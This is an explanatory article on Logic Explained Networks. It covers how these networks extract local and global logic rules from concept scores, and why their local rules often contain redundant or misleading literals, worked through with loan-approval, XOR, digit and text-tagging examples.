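# Local and global logic explanations of neural networks, and why the local ones tend to be noisy and verbose

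## What are local and global explanations, and how are they written in logic?

A local explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output on one input. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs, or over all the inputs that it assigns to one class. Both come from explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. The field usually studies neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. A person who wants to know why a bank's software turned down a loan would learn little from any one of those weights.

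A person can understand a logical rule such as "refuse if the applicant has no verified income". Some researchers have built neural networks that yield such rules. One family, Logic Explained Networks, produces rules for both single inputs and whole classes, but the rules for single inputs often contain terms that did not contribute to the prediction.

### Classifiers over named concepts

A classifier is a function that assigns inputs to classes, such as an email to "spam" or a photograph of a bird to a species. Many classifiers work on raw data such as pixels, and few people can use an explanation in pixels. Logic Explained Networks therefore take *concepts* as input. A concept is a named feature that a person can understand, such as "has wings", with a score between 0 and 1. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes the classifier as a function from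 [0,1]^k to [0,1]^r, where k is the number of input concepts and r is the number of outputs, which are usually classes. To turn scores into logic, the paper treats a concept as true if its score is at least 0.5 and false otherwise.

Some data, such as the entries in a patient's record, already consist of concepts, but photographs need a separate network to supply them. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) used a dataset of bird photographs with 312 attributes of the beak, wings, tail and other parts. One network scored the attributes from the picture, and another used those scores to assign the bird to one of 200 species. The resulting rules explain the species in terms of the attributes, but they don't explain how the first network got the attributes from the pixels. If it scores "hooked beak" wrongly, the error carries over into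 the rule.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define an explanation of such a classifier as a model of low complexity that approximates the original with high fidelity on some region of the input space. For a local explanation, that region is one input and its close neighbours; for a global explanation, it is the whole space. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, similarly say that a local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global one describes the model's general reasoning independently of any particular input.

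### Feature scores and logical rules

Many popular explanation methods produce a number for each feature instead of a rule. The two best known are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of an input and records the model's outputs on them. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most. The linear model's weights are the explanation. If a classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, for example, "sneeze" and "headache" might have positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one.

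Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between a model's output on one input and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

A rule, unlike a set of feature scores, gives a condition. Ciravegna and colleagues offer the example "snow AND tree ↔ wolf", where the double arrow means "exactly when". A classifier with this rule has learned the background of its training photographs and ignored the animal, and a reader can spot the fault immediately. High scores for "snow" and "tree" would raise the same suspicion, but they wouldn't show whether the classifier needs both features or just one of them. Barbiero and colleagues see this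 as the main weakness of feature scores, which rank the features without showing how the network combines them.

Rules also lose information, because the cut at 0.5 turns every score into true or false. A concept at 0.51 then looks the same as one at 0.99. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of two inputs with the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), which both become (0, 1) and so receive the same local rule. A list of scores can show that one feature counts for more than another.

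### A loan model with three concepts

Suppose that a bank's classifier uses three concepts:

- a = income verified
- b = long employment
- c = guarantor

It approves a loan if a AND (b OR c), meaning the applicant needs a verified income and either a long employment record or a guarantor. Each of the three concepts can be true (1) or false (0), so there are eight possible applicants.

| Applicant | a: income verified | b: long employment | c: guarantor | Decision |
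|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

A table like this, with one row for each combination of values, is called a truth table. The rows that result in approval are 111, 110 and 101.

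The example also shows that a list of scores can leave out how features combine. If all eight applicants are equally common, the model approves 3/8 of them. For applicant 111 the output is 1, and SHAP divides the difference of 5/8 into 11/24 for verified income and 1/12 each for long employment and the guarantor. These scores correctly show that income matters most. However, the applicant can't tell from them that the loan would still be approved if either long employment or the guarantor were missing, but not if both were.

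The vocabulary for rules is small.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NOT (¬) | Turns true into false and false into true | NOT c is true of an applicant without a guarantor |
| Literal | A concept or its negation, as it appears in a rule | a, or NOT c |
| AND (∧) | True when both sides are true | a AND b is true of applicant 110 |
| OR (∨) | True when at least one side is true | b OR c is true of applicant 111, who has both |
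| Full conjunction (minterm) | An AND of literals that contains every retained concept once, with the value it has on the input | a AND b AND NOT c, for applicant 110 |
| Disjunctive normal form (DNF) | A rule in the form of an OR of ANDs | (a AND b) OR (a AND c) |
| Fidelity | How often a rule gives the same answer as the model it explains | "Approve if a AND b" agrees with the loan model on 7 of the 8 rows |
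| Complexity | The number of literals in the rule once it is in DNF | (a AND b) OR (a AND c) has complexity 4 |

The "retained" concepts are those that the network keeps for the class in question after discarding the rest. The loan model retains all three.

Fidelity differs from accuracy because it compares a rule's answers with the model's answers rather than the correct ones. If the bank's model approves bad loans, a rule with perfect fidelity approves the same bad loans. Fidelity also depends on which inputs occur. The rule "approve if a AND b" disagrees with the model only on applicant 101, so it would always match the model at a bank where nobody relies on a guarantor alone. A longer rule is not always more faithful. The single-literal rule "approve if a" also agrees with the model on seven of the eight rows, differing only on applicant 100.

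Complexity has to be measured in a standard form because the same rule can be written at different lengths. The rule a AND (b OR c) has three literals, but in DNF, which is an OR of ANDs, it becomes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which has four. Barbiero and colleagues describe their measure as a count of "terms", which could mean whole ANDs or single literals. The PyPI page for their software library, *PyTorch Explain*, shows that they count literals, since it lists a complexity of 4 for (f1 AND NOT f2) OR (f2 AND NOT f1), which has two ANDs and four literals.

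### From single cases to a class

A local rule is an AND of literals that are true of the input. A global rule for a class is an OR of such ANDs. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with pictures of people. The local rule might be "nose AND lips → human" for a picture that shows only a face, and "feet AND hair AND ears → human" for a picture of someone from behind. Joined by OR, they make one rule that covers both pictures: (nose AND lips) OR (feet AND hair AND ears) → human.

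The same step for the loan model, with a full conjunction for each approving row, gives:

(a AND b AND c) OR (a AND b AND NOT c) OR (a AND NOT b AND c)

This rule is correct on every row, but its nine literals are more than it needs. Applicants 111 and 110 differ only in the guarantor, and the model approves both, so their two conjunctions reduce to a AND b. Likewise, applicants 111 and 101 differ only in long employment, so theirs reduce to a AND c. The simplified rule, (a AND b) OR (a AND c), has four literals and gives the same decisions.

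Cutting five literals from a rule matters if people can take in only a limited number at once. Barbiero and colleagues, drawing on psychological studies of memory, put the limit for a lay reader at a complexity of about nine, which the unsimplified loan rule already reaches. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite research that puts the limit at four or five interacting variables. Neither figure comes from an experiment on rules like these, and they measure slightly different things, but a rule with a dozen concepts is too long by either one.

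### First-order logic in name

The developers describe these networks' rules as formulas of *first-order logic*. This language has predicates that can relate several objects, and quantifiers such as "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). For example, it can express "every applicant has a guarantor who has no debts", which relates applicants to guarantors.

The rules that come out of the networks use very little of this. Ciravegna and colleagues begin with a formula made only of concepts, AND, OR and NOT, which logicians call a propositional formula. They then promote it to first-order logic by placing a universal quantifier in front. For the loan model the result is:

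∀x: approve(x) ↔ (a(x) AND b(x)) OR (a(x) AND c(x))

Every predicate has the same variable x, the applicant, so the quantifier adds that the rule holds for all applicants but does not change how the concepts combine. Authors often leave it out, "dropping quantifiers and variables for simplicity", as Barbiero and colleagues put it in their paper on the library.

Adding "for all x" still makes a strong claim. Ciravegna and colleagues fit the network on a finite sample and assume that the rule also holds for combinations of concepts outside it. If the bank's records contained nobody like applicant 101, a rule drawn from the approving rows would be a AND b. With "for all x" in front, that rule would be false of the model, although it would fit every record the bank had.

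### The puzzle of the long local rule

A rule about a single case should be shorter than a rule about all cases, since it has less to cover. This is true of the loan model. For an applicant without a verified income, the value of a alone determines the decision, and for applicant 110 the values of a and b are enough. A rule that covers all eight cases needs all three concepts.

Koriche and Bounia illustrate the difference with a loan model of their own, whose features are age, income and debt-to-income ratio. When the model refuses someone whose income is below its threshold, income alone is a good explanation of that refusal. Across all applicants it may be a poor one, because the outcome can depend on income and debt together. They score an explanation by the probability that the model gives the same answer to an applicant and to another drawn at random from those who share the chosen features.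 The local score is this probability for one particular applicant, and the global score is its average over all applicants. In the three-concept loan model, with all eight applicants equally common, verified income has a local score of 1 for anyone who lacks it, but a global score of 13/16. Adding long employment raises the global score to 7/8, and only the full set of three concepts brings it to 1.

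When explanations must hold without exception, a set of features that is enough to determine the prediction on every input is also enough on any single input, so the smallest set for one input can never be larger than the smallest set for all of them. Bassan and colleagues note that such global explanations often include nearly every feature.

A full conjunction records the input's value on every retained concept, needed or not, so it can be longer than the shortest sufficient explanation discussed in the previous paragraph. For applicant 110 it is a AND b AND NOT c, although a AND b would be enough. The extra literal, NOT c, is misleading because it suggests that lacking a guarantor helped the application. The global rule, (a AND b) OR (a AND c), does not contain NOT c. In other cases the local rule is longer than the global one. Barbiero and colleagues give the formula (person AND nose)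 OR (NOT person AND nose), which simplifies to "nose", so each local rule has two literals and the global rule has one.

Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) wrote in the abstract of *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* that the local explanations of Logic Explained Networks "tend to be noisy and verbose". They gave this as a reason for building an improved version, LENp. Four of the six authors, Gabriele Ciravegna, Pietro Barbiero, Francesco Giannini and Pietro Lió, had helped create the original networks. The paper was published in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The loan model shows both problems. The rule a AND b AND c for applicant 111 is verbose because either b or c could be removed, and the NOT c in the rule for applicant 110 is noise.

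## How does a sparse network produce a rule for one input and for a whole class?

A Logic Explained Network (LEN) produces rules in two stages. First, training pushes the network to rely on only some of its input concepts. Then a fixed procedure runs the data through the trained network, lists the results in a truth table and turns rows of the table into rules. This procedure is nearly the same in every LEN. LENs differ mainly in how they choose the concepts that can appear in a rule, and this choice determines the length of the rule for a single input.

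A LEN can be the classifier itself, in which case it learns from the correct labels and its rules describe its own predictions. Ciravegna and colleagues also train LENs to imitate another model by replacing the labels with that model's outputs. Jain and colleagues used a LEN in this way to explain a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The resulting rules describe the forest only as well as the LEN imitates it.

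### From concept scores to rules

The extraction starts from a trained network and a dataset, and deals with one class at a time:

1. Run every input through the network. Each input has k concept scores and receives one output score for the class.
2. Replace every score, including the output, with 1 if it is at least 0.5 and with 0 otherwise.
3. Write one row per input, with the k concept values first and the output last.
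4. Delete the columns of the concepts that the network does not retain for this class, which leaves m of them.
5. For each row with output 1, write the full conjunction of the m concepts. This is the local rule for the input.
6. Join the conjunctions from all rows with output 1 by OR. This is the rule for the class.

Ciravegna and colleagues call the table an *empirical* truth table. It has one row for each input in the data, so combinations of values can repeat or be missing. In the bird dataset, Barbiero and colleagues kept 108 of the 312 attributes after cleaning up noisy labels. A complete table for those 108 attributes would have about 3 × 10^32 rows, but the dataset has only 11,788 photographs.

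The table can also contradict itself, because the network uses the original scores, not the rounded values. The network may approve only one of two loan applicants with identical rounded values. The table then has two identical rows with opposite outputs, and the conjunction from the approved applicant's row wrongly predicts approval for the other applicant.

### The XOR example

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the procedure with exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. They take a LEN that has learned this function and give it two inputs:

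| Concept scores | c1 | c2 | Output | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 1 | 1 | NOT c1 AND c2 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | c1 AND NOT c2 |

Joining the two local rules with OR gives the class rule (NOT c1 AND c2) OR (c1 AND NOT c2), which is the definition of XOR. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) includes code that trains a small network on all four combinations of 0 and 1 and produces the same rule.

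XOR makes local rules look more concise than they usually are. Changing either concept always changes the answer, so the full conjunction over c1 and c2 in each local rule has no superfluous literals. Few real classes behave like this, and the loan model in the previous section does not.

The tutorial on PyPI for *torch explain* makes XOR harder by adding 100 dummy features, all fixed at 0. If the procedure skipped step 4, the local rule for each input would have 102 literals, 100 of them negated dummies. Restricting the table to the two relevant columns reduces the rule to two literals. The length of a local rule therefore depends on how well the network separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

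### The rule for the class

Inputs with the same values for the retained concepts give the same conjunction, which the class rule includes only once. With m retained concepts there are at most 2^m different conjunctions, which is 4 for two concepts but 1,024 for ten. Ciravegna and colleagues observed that many inputs share a conjunction, so the class rule is often much shorter than this limit allows. By default, PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs* considers only the three most frequent conjunctions and does not apply logical simplification.

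The arrow between the class and the formula depends on the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Ciravegna and colleagues mostly use cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. It penalises both low scores on members of the class and high scores on non-members, so they write the rule as class ↔ formula. They also define two one-sided losses. If y is the correct label and f the output, max(0, y − f) penalises only scores that are too low on members, and the rule becomes class → formula. Swapping y and f gives formula → class. The extraction method is the same for all three losses, and all their supervised experiments use the double arrow.

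### Designs that prune weights

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function (the activation) to the sum. A concept has no effect on the output if all the weights on its outgoing connections are zero.

Ciravegna and colleagues present three designs: the psi network, the mu network and the ReLU network. In all three, the loss includes an L1 penalty, which is a small constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty shrinks the less useful weights towards zero, and pruning then removes the smallest ones.

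**The psi network** limits each neuron to a small number of inputs, usually between two and nine. Halfway through training, the method removes each neuron's smallest incoming weights until the limit is met, and the remaining weights adjust during the second half. Every neuron's sigmoid activation gives an output between 0 and 1, so a truth table can describe each neuron separately. For XOR, one hidden neuron might learn NOT c1 AND c2, another c1 AND NOT c2, and the output neuron would join them with OR. Substituting the hidden neurons' rules into the output neuron's rule gives a rule over the input concepts.

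This makes every part of the network readable, but the pruning leaves the network with too little capacity for difficult tasks. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, add that the errors of the separate layers accumulate when their rules are combined. Limiting the inputs to each neuron also only loosely limits the size of the final rule. Barbiero and colleagues tested psi networks with two hidden layers and, on some datasets, three inputs per neuron, which still lets up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 concepts reach the output.

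**The mu network** prunes input concepts but not hidden neurons. For each concept, the method computes the L2 norm of its outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and divides it by the largest such norm. It removes concepts that score below 0.5, or the user can instead choose how many concepts to keep. The network then continues training with the remaining concepts.

Since the pruning applies to the whole network, every output has to use the same concepts. This is a serious limitation with 200 bird species, because the attributes that identify a gull may be useless for a woodpecker. Ciravegna and colleagues avoid this by training a separate small mu network for each class.

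**The ReLU network** does not remove anything from the trained network. Its name comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For any given input, some hidden neurons output zero and drop out of the calculation. The rest only multiply and add, so together they amount to a single weighted sum plus a constant, known as an affine function. With two layers, for example, the calculation for the active neurons is

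W₂(W₁c + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)c + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

where c is the vector of concept scores, W₁ and W₂ are the weights and b₁ and b₂ the biases. The matrix W₂W₁ has one weight per concept for each class. The method prunes these combined weights in the same way as the mu network prunes concepts, but it does so afresh for each input.

A small ReLU network for the loan model shows the advantage. Let a, b and c again stand for verified income, long employment and guarantor, and suppose that the network approves an applicant when this score is positive:

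a + c + ReLU(b − c) − 1.5

For applicant 110, b − c equals 1, so the guarantor cancels out and the score reduces to a + b − 1.5. The local rule is a AND b. For applicant 101, b − c equals −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The score is then a + c − 1.5, and the local rule is a AND c. Neither rule has an unnecessary literal.

Another network can make the same eight decisions with different weights:

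a + b + c − ReLU(b + c − 1) − 1.5

Here the score for applicant 111 reduces to a − 0.5, so the local rule is a. This rule is too short because it is also true of applicant 100, whom the network refuses. For applicant 110, the ReLU is zero and all three concepts have a weight of 1, so the rule is a AND b AND NOT c, which again includes the misleading NOT c. The combined weights show how the score responds to small changes around one input, not which concepts are enough to determine the decision.

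Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that the affine function holds only in a small region around the input, in which case the local rules of two members of the same class can differ greatly and reveal little about the class as a whole. In their 2023 overview, they recommend a mild L1 penalty to encourage the network to use the same connections for similar inputs.

### The entropy-based network

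Barbiero and colleagues designed the entropy-based network to choose concepts separately for each class without pruning the rest of the network. Its first layer has one set of weights per class, and all classes can share the later layers.

It first measures the relevance of concept j by the L1 norm of the concept's outgoing weights:

γⱼ = sum of the absolute values of the weights that leave concept j

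A softmax function then turns the relevances into positive scores that add up to 1, so that a concept can gain only at the expense of others:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ / τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ / τ)

The sum runs over all concepts. The user sets τ, the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the scores almost equal, while a low one gives nearly all of the total score to the most relevant concept.

With hundreds of concepts most of the scores would be tiny, so the layer divides them all by the largest:

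α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / max α

The most relevant concept now always has a score of 1. The layer multiplies each input concept by its rescaled score, then applies its weights as an ordinary layer would. It also applies a *mask* to the truth table, keeping the column for concept j if α̃ⱼ is at least 0.5.

Suppose that a second bank uses the same three loan concepts and that the first layer of its network has two neurons. Each concept then has two outgoing weights. With τ = 0.6, the default in PyTorch Explain's *Logic layers*, the calculation could look like this:

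| | a: income verified | b: long employment | c: guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weights | 1.8 and −1.2 | −1.0 and 1.8 | 1.1 and 0.4 |
| Relevance γ | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Softmax score α | 0.556 | 0.398 | 0.046 |
| Rescaled score α̃ | 1 | 0.717 | 0.082 |
| Column in the truth table | kept | kept | deleted |

If this bank approves applicant 110, the local rule is a AND b. The noise literal NOT c cannot appear, because the guarantor's column is gone. The mu network's test would have kept that column, because the L2 norm of the guarantor's weights is 0.54 of the largest norm, just above the cut-off. The exponential in the softmax turns a moderate difference in weights into a large difference in scores.

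### What the temperature does to the rule

Dividing one softmax score by another cancels the sum, which leaves a simple expression for the rescaled score:

α̃ⱼ = exp(−(γmax − γⱼ) / τ)

Here γmax is the relevance of the most relevant concept. The score is at least 0.5 exactly when γmax − γⱼ is at most τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ. At τ = 0.6 the limit is 0.42, so long employment, which is 0.2 below verified income, is kept, and the guarantor, which is 1.5 below, is dropped.

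At τ = 5 the permitted gap is 3.47. With the same weights, the guarantor's rescaled score rises to 0.74, and applicant 110 gets the rule a AND b AND NOT c. The comparison is artificial, because a trained network would adapt its weights to the new temperature, but it shows that whether a literal appears in a rule can depend on the temperature setting as well as on what the network has learned.

Barbiero and colleagues set the temperature, τ, to 0.7 for the birds and a dataset of intensive-care patients, and to 5 for datasets on democracies and handwritten digits. They used held-out data to choose values that gave high accuracy in both the network and its rules. On the democracy data, they also varied τ from 4 to 6 and the strength of the penalty by a factor of 1,000. These changes had only minor effects, with average complexity between 1.6 and 3.3. That range of temperatures is too narrow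 to show what would happen between 0.7 and 5.

### The mask in the LENp paper

Jain and colleagues, who build on the entropy-based network, define the retained concepts as those with α of at least 0.5 and describe α as a "normalized softmax". If α were literally a softmax score, this condition would not work, because the scores would add up to 1 and two concepts could pass only if each had exactly 0.5. In any other case the rule would have one literal or none. In the second bank's example, the rule would lose long employment, whose α is 0.398. With three equally relevant concepts, each would score 1/3 and the rule would be empty.

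The paper's examples contradict this reading. One local rule, for a programming question on Stack Overflow, is NOT C# AND .NET, which has two literals. Jain and colleagues must therefore mean the rescaled score α̃, and "normalized" presumably refers to dividing by the largest score. If three concepts are equally relevant, their rescaled scores are all 1 and the mask keeps all three.

### The entropy penalty

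The mask can only shorten a rule if the relevances differ enough, so Barbiero and colleagues add a penalty for spreading relevance over many concepts. They measure the spread by the entropy of the softmax scores:

H(α) = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

The entropy is zero when one concept has a score of 1, and reaches its maximum when all the scores are equal. For three concepts the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms, and the second bank's network has an entropy of 0.83. The total loss is

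cross-entropy + λ × (sum of H(α) over all classes)

The constant λ controls the trade-off between fitting the labels and using few concepts. Barbiero and colleagues used values from 10⁻⁷ for the digits to 10⁻³ for the intensive-care patients. If λ is too high, the network may drop concepts it needs. If it is too low, irrelevant concepts remain within the permitted gap and appear as literals in every local rule.

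One experiment compared the entropy penalty with L1 on a dataset of eight rows and four features. Class y is the XOR of x1 and x2, and class z is the OR of x3 and x4. Both networks used the entropy layer, one with an L1 penalty and the other with the entropy penalty. With L1, feature x3 had a rescaled score of about 0.99 for class y, although y doesn't depend on it. With the entropy penalty, the network discarded the irrelevant features, and the extracted rules matched the true definitions.

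The failure with L1 would make the local rules verbose. In both rows where y is true, x3 is 0, so each local rule for y would contain an unnecessary NOT x3. The formula for the gap suggests that L1 fails because it shrinks the weights of all concepts. Smaller relevances tend to lie closer together, so more concepts fall within the permitted gap. If γmax is below 0.69τ, the mask keeps even a concept whose weights are all zero. The entropy penalty instead acts directly on the differences between concepts. The evidence for its advantage here comes from one tiny dataset, on which the networks trained for 18,000 rounds.

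### Masked concepts still affect the prediction

The mask deletes columns from the truth table without removing anything from the network. Barbiero and colleagues state that their approach does not prune weights, and they give this as one reason it classifies better than the psi network. The 2023 overview instead describes the design as pruning a different set of weights for each class and keeping the concepts with non-zero weights. Under the original formulas, a concept with a rescaled score of 0.49 is absent from every rule but still enters the network at about half strength.

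In the second bank's network, the guarantor enters at 8% of its score, so it will rarely change a decision, but it could for an applicant close to the threshold. Two applicants with a verified income and long employment might then get different decisions because only one has a guarantor, and the rule a AND b could not explain the difference. The rule would be missing a literal that mattered, which is the opposite of the problem with unneeded literals. Barbiero and colleagues separately measured fidelity, which is how often a rule and its network agree.

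### One set of concepts for each class

The four designs give a local rule different sets of concepts to draw on:

| Design | What it removes | Concepts available to a local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Psi network | The smallest incoming weights of every neuron | The same for every input of a class |
| Mu network | Input concepts with small outgoing weights | The same for every input; one set per network, and so per class when each class has its own network |
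| ReLU network | Small weights in the affine function around one input; the network itself stays whole | Chosen separately for each input |
| Entropy-based network | Columns of the truth table; the network itself stays whole | The same for every input of a class |

In the mu and entropy-based designs, the network selects concepts for a whole class rather than for each input. The relevance scores come from the weights, which are fixed after training, so they don't depend on the input. The input only determines which of the selected concepts are negated.

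The selected concepts have to cover every member of the class. The original loan model needs all three concepts to cover its approved applicants, so each of them gets a local rule with three literals, although two would be enough. The same happens with handwritten digits, where Barbiero and colleagues used the ten digits as concepts and used the network to classify numbers as odd or even. Their rules had a complexity of 50, which matches five conjunctions of ten literals each. If the rules have that form, the local rule for a picture of a 3 consists of "three" and the negations of the other nine digits.

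## Why does the rule for one input contain terms that did not matter?

A picture of a 3 gets a ten-literal rule because the extraction procedure writes down the value of every concept the network retains for the class, without checking whether that concept affected the prediction for that picture. Some of the extra literals are only redundant, but others are misleading because they list evidence against the prediction as a reason for it.

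### The network selects concepts for the class, not for the input

If an entropy-based network retains m concepts for a class, every local rule for that class has exactly m literals, however simple the case.

The number of unnecessary literals in a rule depends on the class. If membership requires all m concepts to be true, only one combination of values qualifies, and its rule needs every literal. If any one of the m concepts is enough, 2^m − 1 combinations qualify, and each gets a rule with m literals. With ten concepts, that makes 1,023 rules of ten literals each, although a single literal would be enough in each rule.

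Barbiero and colleagues found a class of the second kind in Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a dataset of political indicators for 202 countries. According to their class rule, a country is not an electoral democracy if it lacks at least one of five things: free and fair elections, elected officials, civil society participation, equal access to power, or an equal distribution of resources. Consider a country that lacks only free and fair elections. If the network retains just these five concepts, the full conjunction for this country is:

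NOT fair elections AND elected officials AND civil society participation AND equal access AND equal distribution

The absence of fair elections is enough to predict that the country is not a democracy. The rule also includes the remaining literals as reasons for this prediction, even though they are signs of a democracy.

The ReLU network could in principle avoid this problem because it selects concepts separately for each input, but its rules are still long. For the digits, Ciravegna and colleagues report a ReLU rule in which every conjunction has ten literals. For the birds, the class rules had an average complexity of 61 for ReLU networks and 15 for mu networks. They attribute the greater length to the variability of the local rules, which leaves more distinct conjunctions to join.

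### The sign shows the input's value, not the concept's effect

Jain and colleagues illustrate misleading literals with a question from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The user asks which collection in .NET, a software platform, to use for adding several objects at once. The model predicts the tag "C#", a programming language often used with .NET.

The model has learned that the words "C#" and ".NET" both point to the C# tag, so it retains both. The question contains ".NET" but not "C#", so the local rule is NOT C# AND .NET. The absence of "C#" made the tag less likely, and the model predicted the tag anyway, but the rule lists that absence as one of the reasons for the prediction.

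The mistake is possible because neither of the two calculations behind a literal takes account of direction. The relevance score γ adds up the absolute values of a concept's weights, so a concept that strongly lowers the class score can be as relevant as one that strongly raises it. The sign then depends only on whether the concept's value reaches 0.5. This gives four possible cases:

| Effect of the concept's presence | Value on the input | Literal | Does the literal support the prediction? | Example |
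|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the class score | 1 | c | Yes | ".NET" in the question above |
| Raises the class score | 0 | NOT c | No | "C#" missing from the same question |
| Lowers the class score | 1 | c | No | "android" in a question that still gets the tag "python" |
| Lowers the class score | 0 | NOT c | Yes | "android" missing from a question with the tag "python" |

The signs of the weights would not be enough to decide this either. In the second bank's network from the previous section, verified income has outgoing weights of 1.8 and −1.2. These lead to different neurons, so the overall effect of verified income depends on what the later layers do with both neurons' outputs.

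The loan model a AND (b OR c) produces the same kind of error. The local rule for applicant 101, who lacks only long employment, is a AND NOT b AND c. The rule is true of the model, since the bank approves everyone who fits it, but NOT b is misleading in the same way as NOT c was for applicant 110. The model's formula contains no negation, so any NOT in a rule for an approved applicant is misleading in this way.

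The direction of a concept's effect can also change from one input to the next. In XOR, changing c1 from 0 to 1 makes the output true if c2 is 0 and false if c2 is 1. A method therefore can't rely on a fixed direction for each concept and class, and has to test the effect on the input being explained. LENp does this by flipping each concept in turn and comparing the model's scores.

### Absent concepts become literals

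Literals for absent concepts matter most in text, because a short question contains only a few of the words in a model's vocabulary. If the model retains m words for a tag and a question contains p of them, the rule for that question has m − p negations. When the retained words are alternative signs of the same topic, as "C#" and ".NET" are, all these negations are misleading.

A rule can consist mostly of absent words even when each absence supports the prediction. In a survey, Jain and colleagues showed people a LENp rule for a question tagged "python". The rule was that "python" is in the body of the question, "android" is in neither the title nor the body, and neither "c#" nor "php" is in the body. Four of the five literals are absences. LENp had already removed the misleading literals, so each of these four raised the score for "python". But most questions on the site presumably lack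 these words too, so the absences do little to explain why this question got the tag.

Mutually exclusive categories have the same effect. When the entropy-based network classifies a picture of a 4 as even, its local rule is:

four AND NOT zero AND NOT one AND NOT two AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT six AND NOT seven AND NOT eight AND NOT nine

A picture shows only one digit, so "four" would be enough. The negations of the five odd digits are at least relevant, because any of those digits would have made the number odd. The negations of zero, two, six and eight are misleading, because those digits would also have made it even.

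The mu network's rule for even numbers also depends on absences: NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine. This rule is correct for every picture of a single digit and has half as many literals, but it does not include the digit in the picture.

Medical data often contain mutually exclusive categories, because researchers divide measurements like age into bands and treat each band as a concept. One rule for predicting a patient's death in the experiments of Ciravegna and colleagues includes "stroke AND age high AND NOT age low". Nobody can be in both age bands, so the last literal adds nothing. The rule comes from Bayesian rule lists, so methods other than LENs also produce this kind of redundancy.

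Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give a similar example. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" is needlessly long, since "drug A" already rules out drug B. Gorji and Rubin propose leaving the classifier's output undefined for impossible inputs, so that a rule has to guarantee the prediction only for inputs that can occur. They prove that this never makes the reasons longer and sometimes makes them shorter.

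Simply deleting every negation would be unsafe because some absences matter. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) used an entropy-based LEN to explain graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*. To make the rules readable, they omitted negated literals from the printed versions and told readers to treat every missing concept as negated.

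The results on artificial graphs show why readers need that instruction. Each graph can contain a house, a grid and a wheel. Class 1 consists of the graphs with exactly two of these shapes, and class 0 of all the others. The printed rule for class 0 includes P3 alone as one alternative, while the rule for class 1 includes P3 AND P4. As printed, both rules would cover a graph with both concepts. The class 0 alternative actually excludes such graphs because it also requires NOT P4, which the printed rule omits.

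### A single row has no shorter equivalent

Boolean simplification merges conjunctions that differ in a single concept, as in the loan model's class rule. Standard procedures such as the Quine–McCluskey algorithm repeat this step until no more conjunctions can merge. A local rule comes from one row, so there is no other conjunction to merge it with.

A better simplifier could not shorten the rule without changing its meaning. With m binary concepts, there are 2^m combinations of values, and a conjunction with one literal per concept is true for exactly one of them. Removing any literal makes it true for two, so the shorter rule is a new claim about the model, and whether it is correct depends on the model's output for the added combination.

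For applicant 101, whose rule is a AND NOT b AND c, there are three literals to try:

| Literal removed | Remaining rule | Applicant added | Model's decision | Can the literal go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | NOT b AND c | 001 | refuse | No |
| NOT b | a AND c | 111 | approve | Yes |
| c | a AND NOT b | 100 | refuse | No |

Nothing in row 101 distinguishes NOT b from the other two literals. The evidence that distinguishes it is in row 111, which the procedure doesn't use when it builds the local rule.

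Sometimes the neighbouring row doesn't exist, which is why simplification fails even on the class rule for the digits. The conjunctions for a 2 and a 4 can't merge because they differ in two literals, "two" and "four". The rows between them would describe a picture that shows both digits or neither, and the data contains no such picture. Each of the five conjunctions therefore keeps its ten literals.

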